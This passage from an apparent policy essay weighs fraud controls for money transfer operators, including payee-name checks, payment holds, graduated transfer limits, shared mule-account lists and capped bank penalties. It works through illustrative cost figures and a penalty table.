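A payee-name check compares the name the sender enters with the name on the receiving account. Large British banks introduced it in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to offer it since October 2025. It works well against a scammer who sends a false invoice with his own account number, but less well against one who has persuaded the victim to pay a stranger. A caller with a cloned voice can say that the money must go to a lawyer named John Smith, and the check will find a match because the account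 belongs to a John Smith. Scam payments were still common in Britain after years of name checks, though nobody knows how many the checks prevented.

Checks can also flag honest senders' transfers, because families spell names in several ways. A Somali recipient may be Maxamed on an identity card and Mohamed in the sender's app. If 3 percent of an operator's 250,000 yearly transfers produced false mismatches that each took five minutes to resolve at $40 an hour, the operator would spend $25,000 a year, or 10 cents a transfer. Software that accepts common variants would reduce the cost but let through a few more false names.

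Since October 2024, British firms with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud have been able to delay a payment by up to 72 hours more than usual while they contact the customer or the police. Western Union similarly held some suspicious transfers, but it was also dropping agents and blocking recipients, so it is unclear how much the holds contributed to the fall in its reported fraud. Some victims will use a delay to check the scammer's story, for example by calling a grandson who is supposedly in jail, but others will confirm the payment because the scammer has told them what to say.

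To spare families who need money urgently, operators could hold only large transfers to new recipients and release the money as soon as the sender answers a few questions. A bank that traces stolen money to an operator's account could follow Thailand's example and hold only the suspect sum.

### Limits that rise with use

Western Union's $400 limit in Montego Bay applied to everyone, whereas a graduated limit starts low and rises as the sender and recipient build up a record. If the limit is set for each sender-recipient pair rather than each sender, it can restrict a regular customer who is suddenly asked to pay a stranger.

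Suppose the illustrative operator allows no more than $300 to a new recipient in the first month. An ordinary $200 transfer still goes through. The operator's ten frauds a year fall from $1,000 to $300 each, which cuts the annual total from $10,000 to $3,000.

If AI tripled the number of frauds, victims would lose $9,000 under a monthly limit, less than they lost before AI with no limit. If the limit instead applied to each payment and scammers persuaded victims to pay three times, losses would be $27,000, almost as much as the $30,000 without any limit.

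Scammers could adapt by finding more victims, which AI makes cheaper, or by paying small sums to a recipient for months before asking for a large one. The limit also doesn't protect money sent to an established recipient whose phone or account a criminal has taken over. Honest customers would suffer most when they need to send money urgently, such as for a hospital bill. An operator could raise the limit after seeing the bill, but AI can forge one. Calling the hospital's published number would be safer but would take more staff time.

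### Shared records

Banks and operators could share data in two ways. One is a list of accounts that have received stolen money, like Thailand's registry. The other is a central store of information about operators and their transfers, so that each bank doesn't have to collect it separately. GAO asked about the second idea in 2021, when it spoke to groups of four banks, five operators and four charities. The reasoning in its findings is useful, but the groups were too small to represent their sectors.

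The bankers told GAO that collecting documents was already largely automatic and that most of the cost was staff time spent analysing risk. A service that stored licences and policies would therefore save them little, while one that analysed transactions could save much more. They also wanted regulators to back the service, because otherwise they would have to repeat the analysis to satisfy examiners. Treasury staff doubted that regulators could vouch for such a service, or that the savings would make operators profitable.

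Two systems for pooling payment data across firms were working at the time. The Transaction Record Analysis Center, which grew out of a legal settlement between Arizona and Western Union, gathers data from several operators on transfers of $500 or more, mostly sent or paid out in Mexico or the states bordering it. The police can search it, but banks can't. In 2020 the five largest Dutch banks set up a company to analyse their encrypted payment data together and alert several banks at once. The company began with corporate customers.

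The strongest objection to data sharing in 2021 was that it would not show banks what happened to money after it reached a country like Somalia. That matters less for fraud, because the stolen money often goes first to a domestic account that the victim's report identifies. A list of such accounts, updated within hours, could let an operator refuse a money mule trying to send the money abroad.

A mistake on a shared list is worse than a mistake at one bank, because the person may lose access to every firm that uses the list. A fair system would separate confirmed mules from people who, like Thailand's traders, innocently received stolen money. It would also remove old entries and allow appeals. Small operators would need cheap access to the list, or it would give large firms another advantage.

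Migrants may have good reason to fear how a government would use the data. OCC staff told GAO that some operators might hesitate to join a government-backed service for fear of misuse. The Treasury's data-sharing rules of June 2026, which treat taxpayer numbers as a possible flag, have since made that fear more reasonable. A fraud database would be easier to trust if the law barred its use for immigration enforcement.

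### Capping the bank's liability

A safe harbour protects a firm from penalties if it meets certain conditions. The US anti-money-laundering act of 2020 contains a narrow one, which protects a bank from penalties for keeping an account open at the written request of law enforcement. A wider one could cover banks that serve supervised operators.

After Congress ordered a study in 2017, the Treasury asked banks whether they would join a pilot in which regulators would give technical help to institutions serving Somali operators. According to GAO, the operators were willing to take part and accepted stricter compliance requirements. The banks were generally unwilling without a guaranteed safe harbour, and some refused even with one. Smaller banks feared that their own correspondents would drop them, and a promise from US regulators could not prevent that if correspondents were free to choose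 their customers.

Paying banks to serve money transfer operators would avoid changing the penalties, but it could attract banks with weak controls. Some bankers and regulators warned GAO that generous tax credits might do this, leading to violations, fines and another round of closures. Merchants Bank's record supports the warning.

A cap on penalties has a similar flaw, because it gives the bank less reason to be careful. Suppose the bank spends $20,000 of its $70,000 monitoring budget for an operator on detailed reviews, which reduce the yearly chance of a penalty from 0.4 to 0.1 percent.

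| Penalty | Detailed reviews | Cost of reviews | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | Yes | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| $30 million | No | $0 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Capped at $3 million | Yes | $20,000 | $3,000 | $23,000 |
| Capped at $3 million | No | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |

The reviews save the bank $70,000 a year without the cap, but with it the bank saves $11,000 by dropping them, and the risk of a serious failure quadruples. The government could offer the cap only to banks that carry out the reviews. The account would still earn the bank $47,000 a year, compared with $20,000 without a cap. But the conditions would have to be specific enough for a bank to know in advance that it had met them. If an examiner could decide afterwards that a review had been too shallow, the bank would again have to guess.

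Fraud is easier to include in such a bargain than terrorist financing because the losses are usually small and fairly regular, so someone can agree to pay them, as British payment firms already do. It makes more sense for the operator to pay than its bank, because the operator sees each transfer and the bank sees only the total. The bank would owe no refunds as long as the operator was licensed, kept its fraud rate below a set limit and used the shared list of mule accounts. If fraud tripled to $30,000 a year, the illustrative operator could refund every victim at a cost of 12 cents a transfer.

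Promising refunds would also attract false claims and might make customers less careful. A small operator might be unable to keep the promise. One with a tenth of the business would expect only $3,000 of fraud a year even after AI had tripled it, but refunding a single victim like the Pennsylvania woman who sent $9,600 in one day would cost more than three years of expected losses. Small operators would need to pool the risk through an insurer or a common fund, which would have reason to refuse careless members.
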